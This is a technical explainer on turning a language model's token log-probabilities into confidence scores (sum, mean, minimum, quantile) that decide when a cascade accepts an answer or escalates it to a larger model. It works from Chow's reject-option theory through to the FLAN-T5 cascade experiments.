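# Token log-probability as a signal for when a language model should stop or escalate

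## From token log-probabilities to a stop-or-escalate rule

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and it assigns a probability to each token it writes. The natural logarithm of that probability is the token log-probability. A value of 0 means the model was certain of the token, and the more negative the value, the less probable the token was. Engineers use these numbers as a cheap gauge of confidence. They reduce the log-probabilities of an answer to a single score and compare it with a threshold. The comparison decides whether the system accepts the answer, stops generating, or escalates, which means passing the case to a stronger model or to a person. (Many papers say "defer" for "escalate".)

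Stop-or-escalate rules are usually meant to save money. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, priced eight models on five benchmarks, and on each benchmark the most accurate model cost roughly 5 to 50 times as much per query as the cheapest. Yet the cheapest model often gets a good share of the queries right. A cascade therefore tries models in order of cost, and each model answers only the queries that the one before it passed on. The most readily available signal for deciding which queries to pass on is the cheap model's own token probabilities. How well such a rule works depends on how closely a model's probability for its words tracks the correctness of its answer.

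### Where the probabilities come from

At each step the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the model writes "all", the token log-probability is ln 0.44, or about −0.82.

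Most systems sample with a temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 without any change to the network. The log-probability therefore depends on whether the software reads it before or after applying the temperature. By default vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, reports log-probabilities from the raw output, before temperature and similar adjustments, so they can differ from the probabilities it sampled from. A threshold tuned on log-probabilities read before these adjustments does not carry over to those read after, or the reverse.

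Each token's probability is conditional on the prompt and on every token already written. The documentation of a model-hosting company, Together AI's *Log probabilities*, shows a model beginning a reply with "New York". The token "New" has log-probability −0.396, a probability of about 0.67, while " York" has a probability of about 0.999998, since little else was likely to follow "New" there. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole output y of n tokens, for a prompt x, as the product of these conditional probabilities:

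P(y | x) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Writing ℓᵢ for ln pᵢ,

ln P(y | x) = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

This is the log-probability of one exact string. A model may assign a high total probability to a fact but split it among several phrasings, so each phrasing has a low probability.

### Four scores

The names of the main scores come from *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024), which adapted Chow's rule, an old rule for classifiers that rejects low-probability predictions. Chow-Sum is the sum of the token log-probabilities, and Chow-Average is their mean. Chow-Quantile is their quantile at a chosen level α, where α = 0 gives the minimum, the log-probability of the least probable token in the output. For all three, a higher score means more confidence, and the system escalates when the score s falls below the threshold t.

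The choice of score can reverse the decision. Suppose output A has 19 tokens at probability 0.98 and one at 0.05, while output B has 5 tokens at 0.75. A has the higher mean log-probability (−0.17 versus −0.29) but the lower total (−3.38 versus −1.44), so a rule that escalates the lower-scoring output would escalate B if it used the mean and A if it used the total.

| Score | Formula | Output A | Output B | First to escalate |
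|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ | −3.38 | −1.44 | A |
| Mean | (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) / n | −0.17 | −0.29 | B |
| Minimum (quantile 0) | min ℓᵢ | −3.00 | −0.29 | A |
| Median (quantile 0.5) | middle value of the ℓᵢ | −0.02 | −0.29 | B |

Output A is fluent except for one very doubtful token, while output B is mildly doubtful throughout. The mean dilutes A's bad token among 19 good ones, the median ignores it, and the minimum depends on it alone. The sum also ranks A below B, mostly because of that token, but it falls with length too. If B had 12 tokens, each still at probability 0.75, its sum would drop to −3.45, below A's, while its other scores would not change. Gupta and colleagues found that length distorts decisions under both the sum and the mean, in opposite directions.

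Whether an output should go to the stronger model depends on what the uncertain token is. In a factual answer, it may be the name or date that makes the answer right or wrong, while the tokens the model is sure of only supply the grammar. It may also be trivial. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) examines a faulty function call (a structured command that a model writes to operate other software) in which the model wrongly added the argument "year=1882". The model was somewhat unsure at "year", but it was also unsure at a token where the alternative differed only in the style of quotation mark, and no formula that uses only the probabilities can distinguish these two cases.

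Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, can be computed from the mean log-probability. Jurafsky and Martin define it as P^(−1/n), the inverse of the text's probability, normalised by length. This equals exp(−mean), so ranking outputs by mean log-probability, highest first, is the same as ranking them by perplexity, lowest first. Output A has a perplexity of 1.18 and B of 1.33. The geometric mean of the token probabilities, exp(mean), also gives the same ranking, with 0.84 for A and 0.75 for B. Bouchard calls this quantity length-normalised probability. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) subtracts it from 1 to get an uncertainty score, which gives the same ranking when sorted lowest first.

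Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing it only between models that share a tokenizer. Mean log-probability has the same problem. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) reports that typical token probabilities vary so much between models that particular models dominate any comparison of raw scores. It corrects for this by first running each model on some training data, then expressing later scores in standard deviations from that model's average.

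### What the threshold decides

Most cascades apply the threshold to a finished answer. In a very simple example from Together AI, a small model sorts an email into one of four categories. The program takes the exponential of the first token's log-probability, and any email that scores under 0.85 is a candidate for a larger model. A clear case scores about 0.99, and ambiguous emails often score between 0.5 and 0.7.

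A threshold can also end generation early when the model looks confident. This saves tokens, but the risk is that further generation would have corrected the answer. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes such a rule based on token entropy, which is related to log-probability and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens at a position. If the mean entropy of a short response falls below the threshold, the system accepts it; otherwise the model continues up to its token limit. The system in the paper also sends the query to a larger model when entropy is too high.

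The remaining use is to abandon an attempt partway when confidence drops, then retry or hand the case over. How the scores are calculated matters more here than on finished answers. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the sum and minimum can only fall or stay level as an output grows. Once either falls below the threshold, it stays there, so abandoning the attempt then gives the same verdict as waiting for the end. The mean can rise again. If A's bad token comes third, the running mean drops to −1.01 at that point, then rises to −0.17 by the twentieth token. A rule that checks the running mean against a threshold of −0.2 would abandon this answer partway but accept it once finished. A minimum over the whole text can't detect growing confidence, because it never rises after an early low score.

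### What a cascade costs

In a two-model cascade every query pays for the small model, and the escalated ones pay for the large model as well. Gupta and colleagues write the average cost per query as

C = c₁ + D × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two models and D is the escalation rate. The cascade is cheaper than sending everything to the large model only while D stays below 1 − c₁/c₂.

In Bouchard's TriviaQA figures, which use prices from May 2026, Llama 3.1-8B cost about $4.40 per million questions and answered 57.9% correctly, while Llama 3.3-70B cost about $40.20 and answered 83.0%. Escalating 30% of the questions from the small model to the large one would cost roughly 4.40 + 0.3 × 40.20, or $16.46 per million, and the cascade would cost less than using the large model alone up to an escalation rate of 89%. This assumes that an escalated question costs as much to run on the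 large model as an average one, which is only roughly true. Bouchard found that the median correlation between the small model's confidence and the large model's cost, ignoring sign, was 0.06 on the factual questions of SimpleQA but 0.33 on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench.

The score's main appeal is that it needs no extra model call, because the model already computes token probabilities as it writes. The formula therefore has no term for the score. The common alternatives do require extra calls. A system can sample several answers and check whether they agree, ask the model afterwards how sure it is, or have another model judge the answer. Bouchard left all of these out of his comparison because the extra calls reduce the savings that a cascade is meant to provide. Ye and colleagues drew ten extra samples per request for their multi-sample methods.

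Token log-probabilities are available at no extra cost only where the provider exposes them. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a request option that returns the log-probability of every output token, along with a few of the most likely alternatives. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list whenever the request also specified a fixed output format, and noted that log-probabilities were not available for reasoning output.

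### Ranking and calibration

Each threshold gives one escalation rate and one level of quality. Moving the threshold across its full range traces the deferral curve, which plots the cascade's quality against the share of cases it escalates. The curve runs from the small model's quality to the large model's. Escalating at random would give a straight line between the two, which on the TriviaQA figures means 65.4% accuracy at a 30% escalation rate. A useful score gives a curve above that line. Gupta and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it. The possible range of that area differs between datasets, so the areas can be used to compare scores on one dataset but not across several.

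The other common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews the literature and puts most confidence methods between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In the paper's simulation, at an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. A cascade would escalate those correct answers and pay for the large model on each.

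AUROC on the small model's answers is still not quite what a cascade needs, because escalating a question that the large model also gets wrong is wasted money. Bouchard derived an exact relation. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two models' accuracies, AUROC₁ the small model's score as a predictor of its own correctness, and AUROC₂ the same score as a predictor of the *large* model's correctness. The gain in accuracy over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is then

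a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

With the TriviaQA accuracies and an assumed AUROC₁ of 0.80, the average gain is 7.3 percentage points if the score carries no information about the large model (AUROC₂ = 0.5). If the score partly reflects difficulty that both models share, so that AUROC₂ is 0.65, the gain falls to 5.2 points, even though the score predicts the small model's errors equally well.

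Calibration is a separate property. A score is calibrated if answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for other scores. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. A score can be well calibrated and still be useless for escalation. Ye and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time and gets a confidence of 0.5 on every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

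A score can also be badly calibrated and still work in a cascade, because it can still rank answers well. Squaring every confidence value, for example, turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.6 into 0.36. If the values were calibrated before, they are now badly off, but the answers stay in the same order. AUROC depends only on which member of each correct–wrong pair scores higher, so it doesn't change. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this for any strictly increasing transformation. The deferral curve also stays the same, because the answers escalate in the same order and only the threshold needs to be adjusted.

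The score that ranks answers best is not always the best calibrated. Ye and colleagues tested eight models on a mixture of function-calling tasks, and the sum was best at ranking correct calls above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.72 for the minimum and 0.71 for the mean. The minimum was the best calibrated and the mean the worst. The average token probability was 0.97 while fewer than 90% of the calls were correct, so the mean made nearly every call look safe. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark and also found that good calibration does not guarantee good ranking.

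In practice, people set thresholds by trial on labelled cases. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had pairs of small and large models make the same 2,100 grading decisions, tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99, and chose the cheapest one that kept agreement close to the large model's. The confidence score was a number the model stated in words, but the same procedure works for log-probabilities and doesn't assume the scores are calibrated. The scores do need to be spread out, and one small model's were so bunched that no threshold came close to the large model's accuracy.

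A threshold found this way is specific to the mix of cases used to set it. Ye and colleagues note that AUROC can be lower on a mixture of tasks than on any of the tasks alone, because scores that rank cases well within each task may be generally higher on one task than on another. In their data, the mean had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.76 on four separate tasks and 0.71 on the four combined. The drop is small, within the margin of error for any single model, but the combined figure is the relevant one for a deployed system that applies one threshold to all its traffic.

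## Theory: when thresholding confidence is the right rule

### Chow's rule

The theory behind these rules began with machines that read printed numerals. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow published a design for reading characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents. A magnetic head turned each character into an electrical signal, which the machine compared with the signals of the possible characters. Poor printing and electrical noise made some signals ambiguous, so Chow gave the machine the option of rejecting a character instead of guessing. In 1970 he published a second paper, on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

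Chow treated rejection as a matter of cost. Suppose an error costs E, a rejection costs R and a correct answer costs nothing. If the machine's best guess has probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, while rejecting it costs R for certain. The machine should therefore accept when (1 − p)E is no more than R, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − R/E

If an error has a loss of E = 10 and a rejection has a loss of R = 1, the threshold is 0.9. A guess with p = 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.5, so the machine should accept it. A guess with p = 0.85 has an expected loss of 1.5, which is more than the loss from rejecting it, so the machine should reject it. If R equals E, the threshold falls to zero and the machine should always guess.

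The 1957 paper also assigns different losses to different errors, because misreading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a 9. A threshold on p is then not enough, because the expected loss also depends on which wrong answer is likely.

When all errors are equally bad, Chow's rule also gives the lowest error rate for any rejection rate. Suppose a machine rejected a guess with p = 0.95 and accepted one with p = 0.80. Swapping the two decisions would leave the rejection rate unchanged and reduce the expected number of errors by 0.15.

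Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, showed that ranking inputs by expected loss and rejecting those above a threshold is the best strategy for three different goals. A designer may assign a penalty to each rejection, as Chow did; cap the error rate among accepted answers and accept as many as possible; or fix the share to accept and make as few errors as possible. (If many inputs tie at the threshold, the system may have to accept some of them at random to hit its target.) A badly calibrated score can therefore still work, as long as it ranks the inputs correctly.

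A large advantage of true probabilities is that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone, as the 1970 paper showed. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.88 makes the machine accept another 5% of all cases. About 89% of those will be right, so the error rate rises by about 0.55 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without any labelled cases.

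### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow assumed that the designer knows how often each character occurs and how noise distorts it, which together give the true value of p. He conceded that realistic noise statistics are hard to obtain. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, found that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when a classifier has only estimates of p.

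Their example has two overlapping classes. In the overlap, the classifier's estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.9. The classifier assigns item X to class 1 with an estimate of 0.92, but the true probability is 0.85. It assigns item Y to class 2 with an estimate of 0.88, but the true probability is 0.93. Chow's rule accepts X and rejects Y, and both decisions are wrong. No single threshold can correct both, because X has the higher estimate. Separate thresholds of 0.95 for class 1 and 0.86 for class 2 would reject X and accept Y.

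Fumera and Roli had proved that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. This is unsurprising, since equal thresholds give Chow's rule. The paper also reports a test in which two classifiers sorted pixels from remote-sensing images of farmland into five classes, such as potatoes and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at rejection rates up to 20%. However, Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels they used to measure accuracy. This favours a rule with five adjustable numbers over one with a single number, so the size of the advantage on new images is unclear.

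Estimation errors are serious when they differ from one kind of case to another, because they then change the ranking of cases. A language-model system that applies one threshold to a mix of tasks runs the same risk.

### Adding a second model

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection. That is reasonable if a rejected character goes to a clerk who will almost certainly read it correctly. In a cascade, the rejected case goes to a larger model, which may also get it wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best rule for this situation.

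For a given case, let η₁ be the smaller model's chance of being right and η₂ the larger model's. Let c be the cost of calling the larger model, measured in errors, so that c = 0.1 means ten calls cost as much as one error. Keeping the smaller model's answer has an expected cost of 1 − η₁. Escalating has an expected cost of 1 − η₂ + c. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when

η₂ − η₁ > c

Chow's rule is the special case in which the second model is always right. Setting η₂ to 1 gives η₁ < 1 − c, where c is R/E. If the second model were instead right 95% of the time on every case, the rule would still be a threshold on the smaller model's confidence, but a lower one. With c = 0.1, the system should escalate when η₁ is below 0.85 rather than 0.9.

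With cheap models, c can be very small. At the prices in Bouchard's TriviaQA figures, a question cost about 0.004 cents on the 70B model. If a wrong answer did one cent of damage, c would be 0.004, and escalation would be worthwhile whenever it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 0.4 percentage points. The decision would then depend almost entirely on which model is more likely to be right.

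Confidence in the smaller model can put cases in the wrong order, as two examples with c = 0.1 show:

| Case | Smaller model right (η₁) | Larger model right (η₂) | Gain | Worth escalating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | No |
| B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | Yes |

Any confidence threshold that escalates B also escalates A, because the smaller model is less confident on A. The best threshold here escalates both, for a total expected cost of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for escalating only B. The difference is small because A is almost worth escalating. It is larger if the budget allows only one escalation. Escalating the one with the lowest confidence then means escalating A, which gives an expected 1.15 right answers, compared with 1.35 for escalating B.

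Jitkrittum and colleagues also proved that a threshold on η₁ alone traces the same deferral curve as the optimal rule if η₁ and η₁ − η₂ put the cases in the same order. The orders match whenever the larger model is equally reliable on every case. They can also match when both models become less accurate as cases get harder, as long as the larger model's accuracy falls more slowly. The orders differ in the table because, from B to A, the smaller model's chance of being right drops by 0.30 and the larger model's by 0.50.

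The result concerns the true η₁, so a working system also needs a confidence score that ranks cases in the same order as η₁. A cascade can fail because the smaller model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, or because the larger model's accuracy varies in a way the smaller model's confidence doesn't reflect. Better calibration of the smaller model doesn't fix the second problem.

With more than two models, the best choice for each question is the model with the lowest sum of error probability and cost. A cascade that compares each model only with the next one can miss that model. If the second model is no better than the first on some question but the third is much better, such a cascade will stop at the first.

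### Three cases where confidence falls short

Jitkrittum and colleagues used this theory to predict three situations in which confidence would do badly, then tested those predictions on image classifiers. They compared thresholds on the smaller model's highest class probability with learned deferral rules, each a small neural network that took the smaller model's output probabilities as input. In one version, the training target was +1 if only the larger model was right about an image, −1 if only the smaller one was, and 0 otherwise. The average of that target is η₂ − η₁, the quantity in the optimal rule. Training requires running both models on several thousand labelled images, but on new images the rule needs only the smaller model's output.

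When the larger model is a specialist, low confidence in the smaller model is a poor guide to whether escalation will help. In one experiment, the smaller model had trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The larger one had trained on all the images from the 119 dog classes but only a fraction of the others. A confidence threshold is as likely to escalate a blurry teapot as a blurry terrier, even though the larger model specializes in dogs. When the larger model had trained on all the images, confidence was about as good as any rule. When it had trained on only 4% or 2% of the non-dog images, confidence did clearly worse than a rule that compared both models' confidence. The learned rules also did better than confidence, mainly at low escalation rates, by picking out the dog images.

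Comparing both models' confidence can also fail. A version of the specialist trained only on dogs was often highly confident about images of other things, so a rule based on this confidence could send it those images too. The paper therefore recommends training the deferral rule on the probability that the larger model gives to the *correct* label, which is low for such images.

**Noisy labels.** If some inputs have random labels, both models are right about them only by chance. The smaller model's confidence on these inputs is low, so a threshold escalates them and wastes money. The experiment used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, with random labels on the training images from 10 or 25 of the classes. Learned rules gave higher accuracy than thresholding confidence over a wide range of escalation rates, because they learned not to escalate images where the smaller model's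 confidence was extremely low. The same happened with a three-model cascade, and on another image dataset with a noise rate of 60%. Questions too ambiguous for any model to answer would presumably have the same effect in a language-model cascade.

**Distribution shift** means that the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. In the experiment, some CIFAR-100 classes had 500 training images each and the rest had only 50, but the test set contained all classes equally. The larger model did better on the rare classes. As the number of rare classes rose from none to 50 and then 75, the learned rules gained a clearer advantage over confidence. The best of them did so by escalating images from the rare classes.

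On the standard versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-100, learned rules brought little or no gain over thresholding confidence. Confidence was also competitive on handwritten digits, where the larger model was nearly always right. There are two reasons to expect this. If the larger model's errors can't be predicted from the smaller model's output, the best a learned rule can do is assume a constant error rate, which makes it equivalent to a confidence threshold. And if the larger model's probabilities are close to the true ones, the learned rule estimates something that a good smaller model already estimates.

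A learned rule can also overfit badly. In a variant of the dog experiment with 8% of the non-dog images, one learned rule did well on its training data but failed to generalize to the test set, even though its network had only two small hidden layers. Replacing confidence with a learned rule is therefore most justified when the larger model is much better on some kinds of input than on others and the smaller model's output shows which kind an input is.

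### From one label to a whole text

All of these results are about classifiers that choose one label from a fixed list. Exactly one label is right, so the probability a model gives to a label is also its estimate of the chance that the label is correct, and the theory can be applied to it directly. Neither the sum nor the mean of a text's token log-probabilities is an estimate of the chance that the text is correct.

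The sum of token log-probabilities is the direct counterpart of Chow's score. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to text by escalating when the smaller model's probability for its whole response falls below a threshold. But the model may split its probability among several correct phrasings, so the probability of a string is not the probability that it is correct. Chow's argument would carry over unchanged if exactly one string counted as right, as with a multiple-choice letter or an exact-match test on a short answer. For a translation or a summary, the string's probability is at best a lower bound on the probability that it is correct.

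This floor becomes useless as the text gets longer. A 50-token answer with a geometric mean token probability of 0.9 has a string probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If the designer applied Chow's threshold of 0.9 to the string probability, a 50-token answer would need a geometric mean of about 0.998 to pass, while a 5-token answer would need 0.979. The costs of errors and rejections don't justify this difference.

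The geometric mean of the token probabilities avoids this penalty on length, but it is not the probability of any event. It is the probability each token would have if all the tokens were equally probable and the string's probability stayed the same. A geometric mean of 0.9 corresponds to a string probability of 0.59 for 5 tokens and 0.005 for 50. The mean has the same 0-to-1 range as a probability of being right, but that does not justify comparing it with 1 − R/E. There is no reason to expect answers with a geometric mean of 0.9 to be right 90% of the time, and on a particular task they might be right 60% or 99% of the time.

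A threshold on the mean therefore has to come from labelled cases. Suppose a team collects 1,000 answers from a small model, runs a larger model on the same questions, and marks everything by hand. The figures here are invented:

| Mean log-probability | Answers | Small model right | Large model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above −0.02 | 400 | 98% | 98% |
| −0.02 to −0.05 | 200 | 92% | 96% |
| −0.05 to −0.12 | 200 | 80% | 93% |
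| Below −0.12 | 200 | 55% | 62% |

Suppose that answers the team doesn't accept go to a person who is always right, and that E = 10 and R = 1. The team should then accept the groups in which the small model is right at least 90% of the time, which puts the threshold at −0.05, a geometric mean of about 0.95. The team should choose the threshold by the accuracy of the answers close to it. If the team lowered the threshold for as long as 90% of *all* accepted answers were right, it would also accept the third group, because 92% of the answers in the first three groups are right. Accepting that group would cost 400 in errors, while sending it to the person would cost 200.

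The best policy changes if the alternative is the large model and c = 0.1. Escalating gains 0, 4, 13 and 7 percentage points in the four groups, so only the third group's gain exceeds c. The small model already does well on the first two groups, and the large model doesn't help enough with the last. No single threshold produces this policy, because it escalates the third group but not the groups on either side. A team that marks only the small model's answers couldn't discover this policy.

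Franc and colleagues' result implies that a table like this can correct the scale of a score but not the order in which it ranks answers. If long correct answers and short wrong ones have the same mean log-probability, they fall in the same group and get the same decision. To tell them apart, the team would need further information, such as answer length or task type.

### Chow's rule one token at a time

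The original theory fits better if the system makes a separate decision for each token, because choosing the next token is a classification problem with the vocabulary as the labels. Narasimhan and colleagues describe a cascade that works this way. At each position, the smaller model computes probabilities for the next token. If the highest is below the threshold, the larger model writes that token, and the smaller model then resumes.

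The rule uses the highest probability in the distribution, which is always the probability of the written token if the system picks the most probable token every time. With random sampling, the two can differ. The model may put 0.95 on one token and draw another that had 0.01. The token-level rule would keep the bad token because it checks only the 0.95, whereas a minimum over the log-probabilities of the written tokens would reflect the 0.01.

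As with whole answers, the optimal token-level rule depends on both models. It escalates when the smaller model's expected loss exceeds the larger model's by more than the cost of calling the larger model. This can be approximated by escalating when the larger model's highest token probability exceeds the smaller model's by a set margin. An ordinary cascade can't use this comparison, because it would have to run the larger model at every token to decide whether to escalate.

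Speculative decoding gets round this by making both models' probabilities available. The smaller model drafts a few tokens and the larger model checks them in parallel, which is faster than writing them one by one. Narasimhan and colleagues used this method to compare the two rules on T5 models with 77 million and 800 million parameters. For English–German translation at the large model's quality, the speed-up over the large model alone was 1.43 times with Chow's rule and 1.79 times with the rule that compares both models. On two news-summarisation datasets, the speed-ups were 1.04 and 1.41 times with Chow's rule, and 1.17 and 1.75 times with the other rule.

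Both rules ran on the same setup, so these differences measure the value of knowing the larger model's confidence as well as the smaller one's. The method is faster than an ordinary cascade but uses more total computation, because the larger model checks every block of drafted text. It therefore doesn't help a system meant to avoid calling the larger model.

Token-level rules minimise the loss at one position, given the text so far, so they can't account for how much an uncertain token matters to the whole answer.

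Even for a single token, the best measure of confidence depends on the loss the designer uses to score predictions. By Chow's argument, the system should escalate when the expected loss of keeping the smaller model's prediction exceeds the cost of escalating. If the loss is 1 when the most probable token is wrong and 0 when it is right, the expected loss under the model's own probabilities is 1 minus the highest probability, so the right rule is to escalate when the highest probability is low. The usual training loss is instead the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. Averaging this loss over the model's own distribution gives the entropy, −Σ q ln q, where q runs over the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, so the right rule for this loss is to escalate when entropy is high.

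Highest probability and entropy can disagree about which distribution is less certain. Suppose one distribution puts 0.6 on one token and 0.4 on another, and a second puts 0.7 on one token and 0.01 on each of 30 others. The first is less certain by highest probability (0.6 against 0.7), but the second is less certain by entropy (1.63 nats against 0.67), because each of its other tokens has so little probability that the log loss would be large if one of them were correct. A system that can escalate only one of the two should escalate the first if it is scored on the share of tokens it gets right, and the second if it is scored on log loss.

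Users usually judge a finished answer by whether a fact is right, a program runs or a translation reads well. For those standards, Chow's argument still supports comparing expected losses, but it gives no formula for estimating them from token probabilities. Experiments must therefore determine whether to use the sum, mean, minimum or another quantile of the token log-probabilities.

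## The first cascade experiments: sum, mean, minimum and quantiles compared

Chow's argument leaves open which summary of the token log-probabilities a cascade should threshold. Gupta and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison, presented at ICLR 2024, and the mean rule for cascades comes from their paper. Across 17 tasks, the mean never beat all the other simple scores, and on three it did worse than escalating at random.

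### The set-up

The cascade used two of Google's instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 models. Base answered first and escalated to Large. Both are small and old by today's standards. Large has 783 million parameters, and the two models averaged 8.4% accuracy on TriviaQA, whereas Llama 3.1-8B got 65.3% in the tests for *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the scores behave than of how much a current cascade would gain.

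Each prompt contained two or three solved examples, and the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The tasks ranged from classifying film reviews to translation. Typical answers were one token long on yes/no questions, about four tokens on TriviaQA and 34 to 54 in translation. The models wrote every answer as text, even class labels, and a classification answer counted as right if it matched the label. BLEURT, a model that imitates human ratings, scored the translations.

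For each score, Gupta and colleagues measured the area under the deferral curve and gave the percentage gain or loss relative to random escalation. Because these are percentages of the area, they can look larger than the changes in accuracy they represent. Random escalation on TriviaQA gives an area of 0.084, so a loss of 13.1% means accuracy, averaged over all escalation rates, was 1.1 percentage points lower.

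### How length gets into the score

The sum can only fall as an output grows, so a cascade that uses it tends to escalate long outputs. In French–English translation, the outputs with the lowest sums were much longer than those with the highest. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) found the same effect in a newer model, Gemma-2-9B, where the log-probability of whole outputs fell with length on every task tested.

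Escalating long outputs is not always a mistake. FLAN-T5 Base's longer translations did tend to be worse, with correlations between length and BLEURT score of −0.20 for French–English, −0.28 for German–French and −0.58 for English–French. Some of the longest had broken down into loops such as "a little bit a little a little". (Part of the correlation may come from the measurement, since *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that a related group of translation metrics marks down longer translations of equal quality.)

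To measure how much a rule should favour long outputs, Gupta and colleagues built an oracle, a rule that uses information no real system has. It escalated the translations on which Large's BLEURT score exceeded Base's by the most. The oracle also favoured long outputs, but less strongly than the sum did.

Dividing by length should remove the bias, yet the mean escalated too many *short* outputs. The likely reason is that FLAN-T5 Base was less certain of early tokens than of later ones. Suppose that in every translation the first five tokens have probability 0.5 and all later ones 0.9:

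| Output | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | −3.99 | −0.40 |
| 40 tokens | −7.15 | −0.18 |

These outputs differ only in length. The sum escalates the long one first because it has more tokens, while the mean escalates the short one first because the five uncertain tokens make up half of its tokens.

The rise in certainty may be partly an effect of averaging, because the average at position 50 covers only outputs that get that far, and those may differ from short outputs in other ways. Certainty also doesn't rise from the first token in every model. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after position 20, but that the first few tokens also had high log-probabilities, because many responses open with stock phrases such as "To solve this problem".

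In reasoning traces, the uncertain tokens recur at the start of each step. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to compute token log-probabilities for solutions to mathematics problems from four reasoning models. An 8-token step beginning "But again" and a 58-token step beginning "Wait, hold on" had almost the same log-probability for their first token, −6.69 and −6.68. The mean log-probability over all tokens in the step was −2.15 for the short step and −0.41 for the long one.

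The paper's simplest remedy is to leave the first token of each step out of the mean. A cascade could do the same, but the paper tested this only as a way to choose training data. Omitting the first token would also discard information if the model chooses the wrong approach at that token.

### One doubtful token among many

Gupta and colleagues argue that, besides the problem of length, both the sum and the mean can hide a few low-probability tokens among many high-probability ones. In one translation, FLAN-T5 Base wrote that a journey always leads to Esitjeni, where the singers visit their "sponsor children". It gave most of the tokens a high probability, but gave a few, including "journey", "singer" and "sponsor", a much lower one.

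The mean log-probability dilutes a doubtful token among the predictable ones. The sum gives that token full weight but also falls as the sentence gets longer, so a short sentence with a badly wrong name can get the same sum as a long sentence with no serious error.

In French–English translation, the minimum picked out bad outputs that contained unknown tokens or repetition. Unknown tokens appear as "??" where the model's vocabulary lacks a character, as in "Lo ?? c Capron" for Loïc Capron. One repetitive output repeated a sentence about a concert recording again and again.

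Escalating an output with an unknown token doesn't always help, because the FLAN-T5 models share a vocabulary and Large can't produce the missing letter either. But some of the longest outputs ended in a run of "??", which a better model could plausibly avoid. A threshold on the minimum won't catch every repetition. Once a loop is under way, its tokens can become highly predictable, and the output may then pass a threshold on the mean too.

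The minimum also has a length bias, because a longer output has more chances to contain a low-probability token. If each token independently has a 2% chance of falling below the threshold, a 10-token output has an 18% chance of being escalated and a 40-token output has a 55% chance. Gupta and colleagues found that longer translations were escalated more often under the minimum.

The 0.8 quantile has the opposite tendency. About four-fifths of the tokens are no more probable than the token it picks, so the score is low only when the model is unsure of nearly everything it wrote. Short outputs are the most likely to score low because they consist mostly of early tokens. One of the lowest-scoring translations was "Obama lays out his reform plan", which looks like a good headline.

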